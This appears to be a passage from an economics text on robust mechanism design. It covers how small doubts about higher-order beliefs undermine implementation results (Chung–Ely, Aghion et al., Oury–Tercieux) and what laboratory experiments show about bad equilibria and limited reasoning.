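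In 1989, Ariel Rubinstein used what became known as the e-mail game to show that behaviour can depend on very remote doubts about what others know. In the following version, two traders each decide whether to open late. In a busy season, a trader who opens late gains 1 if the other does too and loses 2 otherwise. In a quiet season, a trader who opens late always loses 2. A trader who stays shut gets 0 in either season.

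The two seasons are equally likely, and only the first trader learns which it is. If the season is busy, the first trader's phone automatically sends the second trader a message. Each phone then acknowledges every message it receives, including acknowledgements. Every message has a 1 percent chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does. Each trader sees only how many messages their own phone has sent.

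1. In a quiet season, the first trader stays shut.
2. A second trader who receives nothing thinks a quiet season is 99 percent likely, and stays shut too.
3. A first trader who gets no reply knows that the season is busy. Either the message got lost (1 percent) or the reply did (0.99 percent). The first is slightly more likely, and in that case the second trader stays shut. Opening late would therefore lose at least 0.5 on average.
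4. A second trader whose first reply goes unanswered reasons about the first trader in the same way, and so on.

Neither trader ever opens late, however many messages get through. If a busy season were common knowledge, both opening late would be an equilibrium. After twenty messages, each trader knows that the season is busy, knows that the other knows, and so on for many levels, but the doubt that remains at some higher level is enough to keep both from opening late.

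Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2022), in *Continuous implementation with direct revelation mechanisms*, compare two measures of how close such beliefs are. Let d₁ be the distance between two types' beliefs about the state, d₂ the distance between their beliefs about the state and others' beliefs, and so on, with each distance between 0 and 1. The first measure is the weighted sum ½d₁ + ¼d₂ + ⅛d₃ + …, and the second is the largest of the distances. If two types agree through ten levels and differ completely at every later level, their distance is about 0.001 by the first measure and 1 by the second. As the messages accumulate, the traders' beliefs approach common knowledge by the first measure but not by the second.

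### Dominated messages come back

When agents know one another's preferences, a designer can fully implement only Maskin monotonic functions in Nash equilibrium. Palfrey and Srivastava removed most of this limit by assuming that agents also avoid weakly dominated messages. Chung and Ely (2002), in *Implementation with Near-Complete Information*, show that the limit returns if agents may be even slightly unsure of the state. The errors they consider are small by both measures.

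Their example has two agents, two states and three outcomes. The first agent ranks the outcomes c, a, b in both states. The second ranks them a, b, c in the first state and a, c, b in the second. The designer wants a in the first state and c in the second. This violates Maskin monotonicity, because a does not fall in either agent's ranking when the state changes. The designer uses this mechanism:

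| | Second agent sends "left" | Second agent sends "right" |
|---|---|---|
| First agent sends "top" | a | a |
| First agent sends "bottom" | b | c |

In the first state, every equilibrium gives a. In the second state, "bottom" and "right" form an equilibrium that gives c, but "top" and "left" form another that gives a. In that state, the second agent's message "left" is weakly dominated because it leads to b instead of c when the first agent sends "bottom" and makes no difference otherwise. So the mechanism works if agents avoid weakly dominated messages.

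Suppose now that the two states are equally likely. The first agent always knows the state, but the second agent mistakes the first state for the second one time in a hundred. When the second agent sees signs of the second state, they are 99 percent sure of it, but "left" is no longer dominated. If the first agent sent "bottom" in the first state and "top" in the second, the second agent's message would matter only when the second agent was mistaken, and they would then prefer b to c. Always sending "top" and "left" is therefore an equilibrium in undominated messages, and it gives a in the second state. This equilibrium remains even if mistakes are rarer.

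Chung and Ely require that no sequence of undominated equilibria approach a wrong outcome as the agents' information becomes complete. They prove that only Maskin monotonic functions meet this requirement, whatever the mechanism, provided that agents who are indifferent between two outcomes in one state are indifferent between them in every state. If f is not monotonic, some equilibrium that gives f(θ) at θ is also an equilibrium at another state θ′, where f(θ) is wrong. Only weak dominance can exclude this equilibrium at θ′. But the equilibrium messages are undominated at θ, so a tiny probability that the state is θ can make them undominated for agents who are almost certain it is θ′.

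The example requires the second agent to be unsure of their own preferences. Chung and Ely find that dominated messages stay dominated when all agents know their own preferences for certain, so their objection does not affect the second-price auction with private values. It matters more when one party may know more about another's future preferences than that person does. For instance, a manager knows how hard they have just worked, so they may be better than the owner at predicting the owner's future profits, and the owner's attitude to risk may depend on those profits.

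Maskin monotonic functions are more robust because a designer can often implement them in strict equilibria, which survive small errors. Chung and Ely show that slightly stronger versions of Maskin's two conditions suffice with three or more agents, though their mechanism uses an integer game. The finite mechanism of Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues, which uses arbitrarily small fines, also withstands such errors.

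### The seller's challenge

A designer can also get around Maskin monotonicity by having agents move in turn. John Moore and Rafael Repullo showed in 1988 that the designer can then implement almost any function in *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, where each agent's plan must be a best reply at every stage, including stages that play never reaches. *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) illustrates the method with an example by Oliver Hart and Moore.

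A good is worth 14 to a buyer if its quality is high and 10 if it is low. The buyer and the seller both know the quality, but a court cannot verify it. They want to trade at a price equal to the good's value. This rule is not Maskin monotonic, since a price of 10 is no less attractive to the buyer when the good is worth 14, and the seller's preferences do not depend on the quality. The mechanism has three stages:

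1. The buyer announces the quality. If the buyer says "high", the price is 14 and the game ends.
2. If the buyer says "low", the seller can either accept 10 or challenge.
3. After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine of 9 to a third party and may then buy the good for 6. If the buyer accepts, the seller receives both the 6 and the fine. If the buyer refuses, the seller also pays the third party 9, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

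| | Buyer's payoff if the good is worth 14 | Buyer's payoff if it is worth 10 | Seller's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer says "high" | 0 | −4 | 14 |
| Buyer says "low", no challenge | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Challenge, buyer accepts the offer | −1 | −5 | 15 |
| Challenge, buyer refuses the offer | −2 | −4 | −2 at best |

If the good is worth 14, a challenged buyer would accept the offer, so the seller would challenge a false "low", and the buyer does better by saying "high". If the good is worth 10, a challenged buyer would refuse the offer, so the seller does not challenge, and the buyer truthfully says "low". This is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium.

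Now suppose that each party sees only a signal of the quality, and that high and low quality are equally likely. Only the seller's signal is wrong one time in a hundred, and only the buyer's is wrong one time in twenty thousand. If the buyer always reports honestly, a seller with a high signal who hears "low" knows that one of the signals is wrong. The odds are 200 to 1 that it is the seller's, so the seller does not challenge. But then a buyer with a high signal can say "low" and pay only 10, so honest reporting is not an equilibrium.

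The parties also cannot come close to honesty by lying only rarely. If sellers with high signals almost always challenged, a buyer with a high signal would lose about 1 by lying, so they would never lie. The buyer's reports would then be honest again, and the seller would have no reason to challenge. Aghion and colleagues prove that no sequence of equilibria approaches truth-telling as the errors in the signals vanish.

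A different pattern of errors creates an equilibrium in which the buyer always says "low" and the seller never challenges. Suppose that when the signals differ, the low one is almost certainly right. Since a challenge never occurs in this equilibrium, the buyer can attribute a challenge to a mistake by a seller with a low signal. Even a buyer with a high signal would then conclude that the quality was probably low and refuse the offer, because accepting is worthwhile only if the good's expected value exceeds 12. The seller therefore has no reason to challenge, and the buyer regularly pays 10 for a good that is almost certainly worth 14. With complete information, a challenge could not make the buyer doubt that the good was worth 14.

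Aghion and colleagues' general theorem covers every finite mechanism with a fixed number of stages in which agents observe all earlier moves. If such a mechanism implements, in subgame-perfect equilibrium, a rule that is not Maskin monotonic, arbitrarily small errors can give it an equilibrium with a wrong outcome. As in Chung and Ely's proof, the wrong outcome comes from a Nash equilibrium that the stricter solution concept had excluded. Here that equilibrium relies on a threat that the buyer would not carry out under complete information, but the errors make the threat credible.

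This result bears on a dispute about why firms own assets. Sanford Grossman and Hart argued in 1986 that ownership protects people who make investments that a contract cannot reward because courts cannot verify the relevant facts. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole replied in 1999 that a sequential mechanism could make the parties reveal those facts. If such mechanisms fail when the parties are slightly unsure of the facts, ownership may still be needed to protect those investments.

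One response is that some of these errors are implausible. *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016) argues that people usually know their own preferences better than others do, and considers only errors consistent with this. This restriction excludes the bad equilibrium above, where the buyer gives the seller's signal as much weight as their own. It less clearly addresses the failure of honest reporting, because in that case the buyer is much better informed than the seller. *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2017) found that Moore–Repullo mechanisms often failed to produce honest reports in the laboratory, even without any uncertainty about the good's value.

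### One good equilibrium that must survive

A designer who is content with one good equilibrium may still want it to survive small errors. Oury and Tercieux (2012), in *Continuous Implementation*, start from a finite model of what the agents know and believe. A mechanism *continuously implements* f if, for every larger model that contains the original, it has an equilibrium σ with two properties:

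- each type in the original model sends one message for certain;
- g(σ(tⁿ)) approaches f(t) whenever a sequence of type profiles tⁿ in the larger model approaches a profile t in the original.

Types approach one another here by the first measure of closeness, so nearby types can hold any beliefs at high enough levels.

For example, two partners want their shop to open long hours in a busy season and short hours in a quiet one. In the original model, the season is common knowledge. Each partner reports it, and the shop stays closed if the reports differ. The right hours are worth 3 to each partner, the wrong hours are worth 1, and a closed shop is worth 0. Honest reporting by both is a strict equilibrium.

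Now add the following types:

1. A type-1 partner knows that the season is busy but is certain that the other partner thinks a quiet season is common knowledge. The other will report "quiet", so type 1 does too, to get 1 instead of 0.
2. A type-2 partner also knows that the season is busy, but is certain that the other is type 1. Type 2 therefore reports "quiet" as well.
3. Each further type is certain that the other partner is of the previous type, and also reports "quiet".

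A type-100 partner's beliefs match common knowledge of a busy season through a hundred levels, yet two such partners choose short hours in a busy season. As the type number rises, the types approach common knowledge, but partners still choose short hours. To show this, we need to assume only that partners report "quiet" when a quiet season is common knowledge, as they must in any good equilibrium of this mechanism. So the mechanism does not continuously implement the partners' rule.

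Oury and Tercieux prove that this kind of contagion reaches every rationalizable message. Given the good equilibrium, they delete the messages that the chains of best replies never reach. For each type t in the original model and each message m that is then rationalizable for t, they construct types that approach t and send m in every equilibrium that extends the original one. Continuity requires the outcomes for these types to approach the outcome for t. So every combination of rationalizable messages must give f, and the mechanism with the remaining messages fully implements f.

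The message m may be only one of several best replies, and a nearby type could then send a different one. To rule this out, Oury and Tercieux assume that messages may carry small costs. In the original model, everyone is certain that messages are free. A nearby type can give a tiny probability to a state where m costs less than the other messages, which makes m its only best reply.

The converse holds in finite mechanisms. Any message that is rationalizable for a type close enough to t is also rationalizable for t, and agents send only rationalizable messages in equilibrium. So if all of t's rationalizable messages lead to the right outcome, nearby types produce it too. Under the assumption about costs, then, some finite mechanism continuously implements f if and only if some finite mechanism fully implements f in rationalizable messages.

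Partial implementation that survives small errors is thus equivalent to a form of full implementation. This form is less demanding than robust full implementation, because the original model still fixes what each type believes about the state and the others' types, but it is much more demanding than ordinary partial implementation. When three or more agents know one another's types, a designer can partially implement any function, but an earlier version of *Continuous Implementation* shows that continuous implementation then requires Maskin monotonicity.

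### Which errors and which mechanisms

Later papers avoid the unusual assumption of small message costs. In *Continuous implementation with local payoff uncertainty*, Oury (2015) reaches the same equivalence for finite mechanisms by assuming instead that the designer is slightly unsure how much agents value the outcomes. Chen and colleagues need neither assumption for direct mechanisms. They require only that if two reports always give an agent the same payoff, they also always lead to the same outcome.

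Under that condition, the truthful equilibrium survives errors that are small by the first measure if and only if truth is the only rationalizable report. It survives errors that are small at every level if and only if truth-telling is a strict equilibrium. (Reports that always lead to the same outcome count as one.) In the partners' shop, the honest equilibrium survives the second kind of error but not the first. The payoffs are the same as in the earlier game with identical interests, so honesty remains each partner's best choice when there is a small chance that the other will misreport.

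Chen and colleagues show how the two kinds of error might arise with the example of a government that auctions a drilling licence to two companies. The law limits how many samples each company may take, and in the government's model both take the maximum. The second-price auction has a strict equilibrium in which bids rise with the number of favourable samples. This equilibrium survives if each company thinks there is a small chance that the other took fewer samples, but it may not if the companies suspect each other of breaking the law and there is no limit to how many samples they might have taken. The auction also has an equilibrium in which one company always makes the highest possible bid and the other the lowest, so contagion can spread these bids to types very close to the original ones.

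Extra messages can help only against the first kind of error. Chen and colleagues adapt an example from Oury and Tercieux, which we can describe as a dispute between two claimants over a painting. The painting is worth 50 to its owner and 30 to the other claimant, and each is almost certain who the owner is. The designer wants the owner to have it for free. In the direct mechanism, each claimant names the owner, and if they disagree, neither gets the painting and both pay 40. In one equilibrium, both always name the first claimant, even when the second is the owner. A third message, "mine-plus", removes this equilibrium. When the first claimant is the owner, the payoffs are as follows, with the owner's listed first.

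| | Second says "mine" | Second says "yours" | Second says "mine-plus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First says "mine" | −40, −40 | 50, 0 | −40, −5 |
| First says "yours" | 0, 30 | −40, −40 | −35, 0 |
| First says "mine-plus" | 15, −40 | 0, −35 | −30, −50 |

For the owner, "mine-plus" is always better than "yours". Once the owner rules out "yours", the other claimant does best by saying "yours", and the owner then does best by saying "mine". Only honest claims are left, so they also survive small errors. An indirect mechanism can therefore succeed where the direct one fails, so no revelation principle holds for the first kind of error. Chen and colleagues prove that a revelation principle does hold under their condition for errors that are small at every level.

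Contagion also depends on how far people reason. De Clippel, Saran and Serrano (2021), in *Continuous Level-k Mechanism Design*, find that when agents reason only a limited number of steps, requiring continuity adds almost no restriction. They attribute the severity of Oury and Tercieux's requirement to its use of equilibrium. A type-100 partner reports "quiet" because of a doubt about the other's beliefs a hundred levels up. A partner who starts from the assumption that people report honestly and reasons only three steps would not reach that doubt, and would report "busy".

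## What laboratory experiments show about bad equilibria

A proof that a mechanism has a bad equilibrium does not show that anyone will play it. Experimenters can test whether people do by paying them to use the mechanism. Because the experimenters set the payoffs, they know which outcome is right. They can also test whether mechanisms built to exclude bad equilibria produce better outcomes.

Having many equilibria is not always a problem. Suppose a buyer and a seller bargain by sealed bid over a good worth between 0 and 100 to each of them. Each names a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. In one equilibrium, the buyer always offers 0 and the seller always asks for 100, so they never trade. Yet in the eight experiments described in *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, subjects captured a large part of the gains from trade. Their behaviour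 broadly fitted an equilibrium in which each side's price rises linearly with the good's value to them.

Mechanisms with dominant strategies, on the other hand, have often done worse than theory predicts. Saijo and Yamato (2007), in *セキュア遂行* ("Secure implementation"), review several experiments. In second-price auctions, subjects seldom bid their true values. In the *pivotal mechanism*, each agent reports a net benefit from a public project, which may be negative, and the project goes ahead if the reports add up to at least zero. An agent whose report changes the decision pays for the loss this causes the others. At most about half of subjects chose a dominant strategy in this mechanism. Kawagoe and Mori found that just under 20 percent reported truthfully when given only an explanation of the rules, and that nearly half chose a dominant strategy when also given a table of payoffs.

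### Secure implementation

Both of these mechanisms have bad Nash equilibria alongside the truthful one, and Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato suspected that this was part of the problem. Their remedy was secure implementation, in which a single mechanism implements f both in dominant strategies and in Nash equilibrium. In *Secure implementation*, they prove that, with private values, this is possible if and only if f is strategy-proof and satisfies the *rectangular property*. For any true profile θ and any profile of reports θ′, this property requires that

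if uᵢ(f(θ′), θᵢ) = uᵢ(f(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ′), θᵢ) for every agent i, then f(θ′) = f(θ).

The equation means that agent i, facing the others' reports θ₋ᵢ′, is indifferent between reporting θᵢ′ and telling the truth. Truth is always a best reply under a strategy-proof rule, so θᵢ′ must be one too. If this holds for every agent, θ′ is a Nash equilibrium and must give the right outcome. Conversely, in any Nash equilibrium of the direct mechanism, each agent's report is at least as good for them as the truth, and strategy-proofness means it can't be better. The rectangular property then ensures that the outcome is right. Any rule that can be securely implemented can therefore be securely implemented by its direct mechanism, which is a revelation principle for secure implementation.

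The second-price auction fails this test. Say one trader values the stall at 20 but bids 40, and the other values it at 30 but bids 0. The first trader wins for free and would still do so by bidding 20. The second loses and would still lose by bidding 30. Both are therefore indifferent between these bids and truthful ones, but the stall goes to the trader who values it less.

Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato proposed secure implementation as a benchmark for experiments. They wrote that if even secure mechanisms fail in the laboratory, "there is very little hope that anything will work".

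Cason, Saijo and colleagues (2006) compared a secure mechanism with the pivotal mechanism in *Secure Implementation Experiments*. Saijo and Yamato describe the design. The 80 subjects, in Tokyo or at Purdue University in Indiana, each used only one mechanism. They played eight or ten rounds, with a new opponent each time, which gave 180 pairs of choices for each mechanism. Each subject chose a number from 1 to 25 using a table of payoffs, without seeing the rules behind it.

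In the pivotal mechanism, the project was worth −6 to one subject and 8 to the other, so it should have gone ahead. In the secure mechanism, the two subjects chose the level of a free public good, and their favourite levels were 12 and 17. The level was the average of their reports r₁ and r₂, and payments made the first subject's payoff equal to

−½[(r₁ − 12)² + (r₂ − 12)²].

The best value of r₁ is 12 whatever r₂ is, and the second subject's payoff has the same form. Because the payoff table was rounded, a report one step from the truth sometimes earned the same payoff as the truth, but truth-telling was still the only Nash equilibrium.

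| | Pivotal mechanism | Secure mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibria among the 625 possible pairs of choices | 327 | 1 |
| Equilibria with the wrong outcome | 165 | 0 |
| Pairs in which both subjects played a dominant strategy | 50% | 81% |

Subjects almost never reached the bad equilibria, so the difference between 50 and 81 percent is weaker support for removing extra equilibria than it appears. In the pivotal mechanism, 90 pairs did not consist of two dominant strategies. Of these, 60 were other equilibria with the right outcome, 29 were not equilibria, and one was a bad equilibrium. The project wrongly failed to go ahead in all 29 non-equilibrium pairs, so only one of the 30 wrong outcomes was an equilibrium.

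One reason may be that the bad equilibria benefited only one of the subjects, so the other had no reason to go along with them. Stopping the project could raise the first subject's payoff from 210 points to 294, but it left the second with at most 182, compared with 196 or 210 if both played dominant strategies.

The two mechanisms also differed in how much mistakes reduced subjects' payoffs. In the pivotal mechanism, many misreports had no effect on a subject's payoff, which is also why it had so many equilibria. In the secure mechanism, any report more than one step from the truth lowered the subject's payoff. Equally careless subjects would therefore have learned more from their mistakes in the secure mechanism. Cason and colleagues' comparison does not separate this effect from that of having fewer equilibria. It also does not show how either mechanism would work for people who have to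 understand the rules without a payoff table, which, as Saijo and Yamato point out, people rarely have outside the laboratory.

### Stopping after four steps

Glazer and Rosenthal doubted that people would carry out the many rounds of deletion that the Abreu–Matsushima mechanism relies on. Sefton and Yavaş (1996), in *Abreu–Matsushima Mechanisms*, tested this with 180 students at Pennsylvania State University.

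In the first experiment, 90 subjects played a game in pairs. Each earned 480 points if both chose red and 240 if both chose blue. If their choices differed, they earned nothing. As in Glazer and Rosenthal's example, the designer wanted both players to choose blue, the worse equilibrium for them. Sefton and Yavaş split the game into 4, 8 or 12 equal pieces, with 30 subjects in each version. Subjects chose a colour for every piece in advance, and whoever chose red earliest was fined 90 points. If they tied, both were fined.

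With 8 or 12 pieces, each piece is worth at most 60 points, which is less than the fine. Repeated deletion therefore leaves only the all-blue plan, as it left only honest ballots in the market hall. With 4 pieces, a piece can be worth 120 points, and copying the opponent's plan is always a best reply, so all-blue is only one of many equilibria. Subjects played 14 paid rounds against different opponents and earned $12.60 on average.

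| Pieces | Is all-blue the only rationalizable plan? | Subjects who chose all-blue |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | No | 29 of 30 in the last round |
| 8 and 12 | Yes | About 1 in 30 over the last seven rounds |

Almost all subjects followed the all-blue plan when the mechanism only partially implemented it, but few did when the mechanism fully implemented it. With 8 or 12 pieces, subjects typically chose blue three or four times and then red for the rest. With 12 pieces, two subjects who both switched to red after four blues earned 310 points each, compared with the 240 they would have earned from all-blue.

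Sefton and Yavaş conclude that people carry out only about four rounds of deletion. But subjects who stopped there may have doubted that others would go further. For someone who plans four blues out of 12, adding a fifth gains 50 points against an opponent who also plans four and 20 against one who plans more, but loses 40 against one who plans fewer. If half the opponents plan fewer than four, 30 percent plan four and 20 percent plan more, the fifth blue loses a point on average. Even a subject who understood the whole argument would then have a reason to stop.

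Similar arithmetic may explain the result with 4 pieces, where three or four blues already reach the end of the game or come close. Planning three blues earns 30 points more than all-blue against an opponent who also plans three, but 150 points less against an opponent who plays all-blue. If at least a fifth of opponents play all-blue and the rest plan three blues, all-blue is the better choice.

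In the second experiment, with another 90 subjects, the blue equilibrium was better for both players, but choosing blue was riskier. Over all 14 rounds, subjects chose all-blue 43 percent of the time with 4 pieces and 38 percent with 12. With 8 pieces, 11 of the 30 subjects chose all-blue in the first round, but none did in the last. So the mechanism mostly failed even when its intended outcome was good for the players.

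Abreu and Matsushima had suggested that a designer could explain the mechanism's logic to the subjects. Sefton and Yavaş did not, because they worried that subjects might then do what they thought the experimenter wanted. They also noted that an explanation would persuade a subject only if that subject believed it had persuaded the others.

Glazer and Perry later proposed a sequential version, in which the players take turns and whoever makes the last unwanted choice pays the fine. They thought people would find it easier to reason backwards from the end. In *Implementation by Iterative Dominance and Backward Induction*, Katok, Sefton and Yavas (2002) compared the two versions with 174 subjects. The game had 10 pieces and a fine of 50 points. The intended equilibrium paid each player 100 points, while the outcome they would prefer without the fine paid 200 before the fine was deducted.

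| | Simultaneous version | Sequential version |
|---|---|---|
| Undominated plans | 95% | 98% (second movers) |
| Games with the intended outcome, all paid rounds | 15% | 10% |
| Games with the intended outcome, last round | 30% | 18% |

Almost everyone took the first step of reasoning, but few pairs reached the last one, and the sequential version did no better. Katok and colleagues also found that subjects moved towards the intended outcome with experience, starting with three or four of the choices the designer wanted and gradually adding more. The limit on their reasoning was therefore not fixed, though 14 paid rounds are too few to show where they would have settled. Groups also differed widely. In the last seven rounds of the simultaneous version, the intended outcome occurred in 59 percent of games in one session and in no games in two others.

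### When a fine provokes retaliation

The Moore–Repullo mechanism has only three stages, so a limit of three or four steps of reasoning does not easily explain the lies that Aghion and colleagues observed. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021) report in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* that the large fines meant to keep people honest cause trouble themselves, because people retaliate against those who make legitimate challenges.

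The payoffs in Hart and Moore's example suggest how this might happen. If the buyer falsely says "low" and the seller challenges, refusing the offer that follows costs the buyer only 1 more than accepting it, but reduces the seller's payoff from 15 to at most −2. A buyer who is angry about the fine may think this worthwhile.

A seller who doesn't challenge gets 10, so challenging is better only if the probability of retaliation is below 5/17, or about 29 percent. If sellers hesitate, lying becomes attractive. A buyer who would accept the offer after a challenge gains 4 if the lie goes unchallenged and loses 1 if it is challenged, so the buyer gains on average by lying if the chance of a challenge is below 80 percent.

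Fehr and colleagues show that they can explain their subjects' behaviour by adding *reciprocity* to the theory, meaning that people will give up money to reward kind treatment or punish unkind treatment. If the buyer really prefers to refuse, the threat to refuse is credible, and an unchallenged lie can be part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium without any failure of reasoning. The original proof excludes this equilibrium only under the assumption that agents care about nothing but their own payoffs.

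Fehr and colleagues used their model of reciprocity to develop a new mechanism, which achieved high rates of truth-telling and efficiency. Their finding also complicates the choice between large and small fines. The Abreu–Matsushima mechanism's small fines should give people less reason to retaliate, but keeping them small requires a long chain of reasoning.

*Getting Dynamic Implementation to Work* (Chen, Holden and colleagues, 2023) develops another alternative, the *simultaneous report mechanism*. This two-stage mechanism can fully implement any social choice function when the agents know one another's preferences. It requires only *initial rationalizability*, under which agents need to believe in one another's rationality only at the start. Unlike Moore and Repullo's mechanism, it also still works when agents have small doubts about the state.

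In the laboratory, the mechanism worked well both when subjects knew the state and when they were slightly unsure of it. Chen and colleagues found that it produced more truth-telling and greater efficiency than several earlier mechanisms, and that subjects were willing to use it when they had a choice. Their willingness matters because the parties to a contract have to accept it before any dispute arises. But the designers both removed the bad equilibria and made the mechanism work under many different assumptions about how people reason, so the experiment does not show which change explains the success.

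### Bad equilibria or limited reasoning

The clearest evidence that people reach bad equilibria comes from Brown, Park and Velez's experiment with beginners and experts. Meaningful labels reduced the frequency of the bad equilibrium by 39 percentage points, so it must have occurred at least 39 percent of the time with neutral labels. No worker loses from that equilibrium, whereas every bad equilibrium of the pivotal mechanism made one of the two subjects worse off. This difference fits Jackson's argument that bad equilibria are most worrying when the agents prefer them.

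Other failures have little to do with which equilibria exist. In *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms*, Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2024) tested four mechanisms for the *uniform rule*, which rations a good among people who each have an ideal amount. Saijo and Yamato list this rule among those with bad Nash equilibria. In the basic version, truth-telling is a dominant strategy. Subjects did much better in a second version that gave them non-binding feedback while they were choosing their reports. The two versions are strategically equivalent, so the difference cannot come from their equilibria. Kawagoe and Mori's payoff table also improved behaviour without changing the game.

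A third version was *obviously strategy-proof*, meaning that whenever an agent chooses, even the worst outcome from following the dominant strategy is at least as good as the best outcome from departing from it. This property was supposed to make the dominant strategy easier to recognize, but it did not improve results. A sequential version without dominant strategies modestly improved them. A mechanism that looks simpler in theory may therefore not be easier to use.

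Experiments on other games suggest that people reason only a few steps ahead. Wang (2025), summarizing them in *Dominance-Solvable Games*, writes that nearly everyone carries out at least one step of repeated deletion and that the median is two. *Level-k* models build this limit into the theory. They assume that level-0 agents follow a simple rule, such as telling the truth or choosing at random. Level-1 agents choose a best reply to level 0, level-2 agents to level 1, and so on. In 2019, De Clippel, Saran and Serrano developed a theory of *level-k implementation*, in which the designer wants the right outcome from agents who reason this way.

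The level-k model fits part of Sefton and Yavaş's results well. Suppose level-0 subjects always choose red. With 8 or 12 pieces, the best reply is to choose blue once and then red, the best reply to that is to choose blue twice and then red, and so on, so a level-k subject chooses blue k times. Subjects who chose blue three or four times would then be at level 3 or 4. But with 4 pieces, the best reply to all red is all red, so subjects at every level should choose red. Almost all of them ended up choosing blue. If level-0 subjects always chose blue instead, the model would fit the game with 4 pieces but not the longer ones. A designer who relies on level-k reasoning therefore needs to know what level-0 agents do, which may be as hard to find out as what agents believe.

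If people stop after three or four rounds of deletion, the contraction property gives the street-lighting planner good protection only when γ is well below the limit. This assumes that traders would reason about lighting as subjects did in Sefton and Yavaş's game, which had no private information. With private values and strict incentives, traders would need only one round of deletion. The secure mechanism nearly met those conditions, and both subjects told the truth in 81 percent of pairs.
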